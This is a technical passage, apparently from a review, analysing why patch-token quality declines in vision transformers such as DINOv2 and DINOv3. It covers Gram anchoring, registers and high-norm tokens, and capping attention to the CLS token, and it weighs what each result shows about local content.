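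The fall in segmentation performance could come from a component that is shared by all patches of an image but differs between images. A vector shared by all images cannot explain it, because a linear readout can cancel that vector with its bias term. If every patch token in a dog photograph gains some of the image's summary, the grass tokens also carry evidence for "dog". A readout with the same weights for every image may then label the grass as dog, even if the tokens still describe the grass as well as before. Subtracting each image's mean token before fitting the readout would test this.

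That explanation can't be complete either. A component common to all patches of an image would raise their similarities together, but the maps became noisy, with high values at scattered, unrelated patches. The patches must also have changed in different ways. Cosine similarity rose and segmentation got worse as training continued, so the correlation between them does not show which of these changes made segmentation worse.

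In the finished model, the best block also differed between local tasks. Segmentation, like classification, improved steadily through all 40 blocks, while depth estimation, tracking and matching points between views of an object peaked around block 32, where results were slightly better than at the last block.

### What Gram anchoring preserves

The *DINOv3* paper introduces Gram anchoring to stop the decline. It takes an earlier checkpoint with good patch tokens, which it calls the Gram teacher, and trains the current model to reproduce that checkpoint's similarities between patches. Scale every patch token of an image to length 1, and let X hold the current model's tokens and Y those of the Gram teacher. The loss is

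|XXᵀ − YYᵀ|².

Each entry of XXᵀ is the cosine between two patches, so the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' cosines. Because the tokens are not centred, the loss also constrains their shared mean component. The tokens can change as long as their cosines stay the same.

DINOv3 switched the loss on after 1 million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20K, it rose from 50.3 to 53.6 mIoU. It reached 55.7 when the Gram teacher processed images at twice the resolution and the current model matched a smoothed, downsampled version of the teacher's tokens. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. A Gram teacher from 1 million iterations gave worse results than one from 100,000 or 200,000, as expected if its own similarities had already deteriorated.

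Such a fast recovery suggests that the network could still compute good local features. It does not show that the degraded tokens contained them, because training with the new loss changed the weights that produce the tokens.

The loss also does not constrain what a linear decoder can read across images, because it depends only on the cosines within each image. For tokens of length 1, those cosines determine the average similarity, both raw and centred, the effective rank, and the CKA with that image's pixels. If X becomes XQ, where Q is a rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ and the loss does not change. Using the same rotation for all images is harmless, since a decoder can rotate its weights to match. But if a network rotated BASE differently for every image, the loss would still be zero, yet a decoder fitted on some images would fail on others, and tokens from two crops of the same photograph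 would no longer match.

The example shows why Gram anchoring doesn't necessarily improve every local property, although trained networks are unlikely to apply random rotations. Weng and colleagues tested this by adding Gram anchoring to ViT-B and ViT-L for the last 40 of 300 epochs. In one version, the first Gram teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the model trained with iBOT. In the other, it was a checkpoint of the model trained with DINO alone. Both versions replaced the Gram teacher every ten epochs with the current model's averaged weights.

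In ViT-B, Gram anchoring mainly improved matching. Correct matches rose from 24.8% to 30.1% with the iBOT teacher and to 40.8% with the DINO teacher, close to the roughly 42% that DINO reached without iBOT. The DAVIS tracking score rose from 55.5 to 57.6 and 61.4, respectively. Appearance decoding showed only small gains and losses.

In ViT-L, the DINO teacher improved decoding for all six groups of targets in the last block, though the scores remained below those of DINO alone. Matching accuracy fell but tracking improved, so even two tests that rely on cosines between views can disagree. The DINO teacher also raised the effective rank in both ViT-B and ViT-L, but matching improved only in ViT-B.

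Weng and colleagues hypothesize that a Gram teacher passes on whichever property it has kept. Compared with DINO plus iBOT, DINO alone matched patches better in ViT-B and had more decodable appearance in ViT-L, which is where the DINO teacher helped.

### High-norm tokens and registers

DINOv3 uses registers, which kept the lengths of its patch tokens stable, so unusually long tokens did not cause its decline. The long tokens that Darcet and colleagues found in the largest DINOv2 model separated from the others around block 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Of the six model sizes tested, only the three largest had such tokens. They mostly occur at patches that closely resemble their neighbours, so losing local content there would do the model little harm.

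The decoding results above showed that linear models can recover more about the image and less about the patch from long tokens than from ordinary ones. A classifier given a single long token identified the model of an aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token, while the average error in predicted position was 5.09 for long tokens and 0.79 for ordinary ones. Long tokens still contain some information about position, since predictions of position from them were 22.8% accurate, which is far above chance with hundreds of possible positions. The pixel errors are harder to judge without the error of a decoder that always predicts the average patch.

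The unusually long patch tokens largely disappeared in the models that Darcet and colleagues trained with registers. In a DINOv2 ViT-L, registers raised linear segmentation on ADE20K from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU. The improvement was far larger for LOST, a method that finds objects from the similarities between patches. It located an object correctly in 55.4% of VOC 2007 images, up from 35.3%. In the supervised DeiT-III, segmentation rose by only 0.2 points, while object discovery rose from 11.7% to 27.1%. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, object discovery fell slightly.

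This contrast is more consistent with distorted similarities than with a widespread loss of content. A linear readout has little to gain because it can ignore some unwanted components and long tokens are rare. DINOv3 reports no segmentation gain from registers in a short training run of its largest model, which scored 53.2 without them and 53.0 with them.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) gives an example of how cosine similarity can obscure image-dependent content. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the longest register token had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images. Other researchers had seen similarly high values for long patch tokens and concluded that these tokens did not depend on the image. Lappe and Giese found that a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine, and that layer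 normalization scales them down before attention uses the token.

By the identity for the average cosine, a value of 0.9989 means that differences between images account for only 0.11% of the squared length. Those differences can still be useful, since linear classifiers can predict the image class from long patch tokens. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of token if one computes cosines and the other fits a classifier.

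The way long tokens arise is also consistent with compression. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons that add very large values to the affected tokens. If a token's original content has a length of 54 and these neurons add a perpendicular vector that brings the total length to 523, the original content is still present but makes up only about 1% of the squared length.

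### Limiting attention to the CLS token

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for an earlier cause by tracking patch tokens through DINOv2 ViT-L on 100 photographs. They call a background patch "rogue" if the CLS token attends to it more than to any patch of an object. In the middle of the network, rogue patches attended unusually strongly to the CLS token, with a weight that reached 0.40 at layer 15. Their token vectors grew sharply in length only around layer 17, and the CLS token began to attend strongly to them around layers 18 to 20.

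Ma and colleagues tested whether the first change causes the others by limiting the attention weight from each patch to the CLS token. They applied the limit in every block and divided the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their existing attention weights, without changing the model's parameters.

| Maximum attention to CLS | Length of rogue tokens | Length of object tokens | Length of other background tokens |
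|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 523.0 | 56.7 | 53.8 |
| 0.3 | 354.3 | 55.3 | 52.6 |
| 0.2 | 288.8 | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 173.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| 0 | 124.1 | 51.3 | 49.3 |

Each tighter limit on this attention shortened the rogue tokens further, and blocking it entirely cut their length by 76.3%. This is good evidence that attention to the CLS token helps make them so long. It is not the only cause in this model, because the rogue tokens remained more than twice as long as the others. The reduction was 88.9% in the largest DINOv2 model but only 18.0% in OpenCLIP.

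Ma and colleagues also tried two stronger repairs. The first, which they call surgery, removes directions associated with the CLS token from the values that attention takes from patches. The second fine-tunes the model with a penalty on extreme attention to the CLS token. Both repairs also block the attention itself. The first two rows of the next table give the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which an algorithm located an object from patch similarities. The last row gives mIoU on VOC 2012 for matching OpenCLIP's patch tokens to class names.

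| Model | Unmodified | Attention blocked | Surgery | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 60.1 | 61.7 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, largest | 52.4 | 62.1 | 65.3 | – |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L | 33.4 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 45.1 |

For comparison, the DINOv2 models trained with registers scored 65.6 and 64.8 on object discovery.

In a simplified model from the same paper, patches converge towards the CLS token through a form of compression. The model has no MLPs or normalization, and the CLS token doubles in length at every layer. If every patch gives at least a share ε of its attention to the CLS token, the largest distance between a patch and that token, relative to the token's length, is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2 per layer. With ε = 0.4, at most 11% of the largest initial relative distance remains after ten layers. Each layer keeps a patch's difference from the CLS token and adds a weighted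 average of the other patches' differences, but the CLS component grows faster than these differences. Real networks have other layers that could remove the difference.

### Did the repairs uncover local content?

The improvements do not establish that the rogue tokens contained their local content all along and that removing global content uncovered it. Ma and colleagues blocked attention in every transformer block, which makes the network compute different tokens. The original tokens may have lost their local content, and blocking attention may have prevented the loss. Improvements from editing finished tokens would be strong evidence that the content was already there, because applying the same fixed operation to every finished token cannot add information about its patch. Removing DINOv3's large coordinates after training is an edit of that kind.

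Some of the new tokens' content could also come from other patches. If a patch places 40% of its attention on the CLS token and we block this, its weights on all other tokens grow by two thirds. Where those weights favour nearby patches, the token for a patch of sky mixes in more sky from its surroundings. The token then describes the area better, which can improve object discovery even if it retains no more information about the patch's own pixels.

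Removing misleading content may be enough on its own. A background token that strongly encodes "dog" is similar to the dog's patches, so an algorithm groups them together. Removing the "dog" component prevents this, even if the background token contains nothing about its own patch.

Some of the gains may not involve the rogue tokens. OpenCLIP gained 7.2 points in segmentation although its rogue tokens became only 18% shorter, while the ViT-L version of DINOv2, whose rogue tokens became 76.3% shorter, gained 1.6 points in object discovery. The tasks differ, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. But the VOC 2012 score for OpenCLIP leaves out the background, which by definition contains all the rogue tokens, so that gain must come from patches on objects, whose tokens became only 2.8% shorter.

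Training a model differently from the start provides even weaker evidence about the original tokens. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) trained a DINOv2 model with separate normalization layers for CLS and patch tokens. Average segmentation improved from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.1%. The segmentation gain could come from keeping more local content in the patch tokens, making that content easier to read, or learning better object categories.

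A decoder fitted only on the rogue tokens of the unmodified model would test whether they still encode their patches' colour, edges or texture, which Ma and colleagues' benchmarks do not measure. If it recovered these properties about as well as a decoder for the same patches at layer 12, before their attention to the CLS token rises, the content would be compressed. Rogue tokens often lie in uniform areas, so the comparison also needs a decoder that predicts each patch from a neighbouring ordinary token. If the rogue token predicted the patch no better than its neighbour did, there would be no sign that it had kept any information of its own in linear form.
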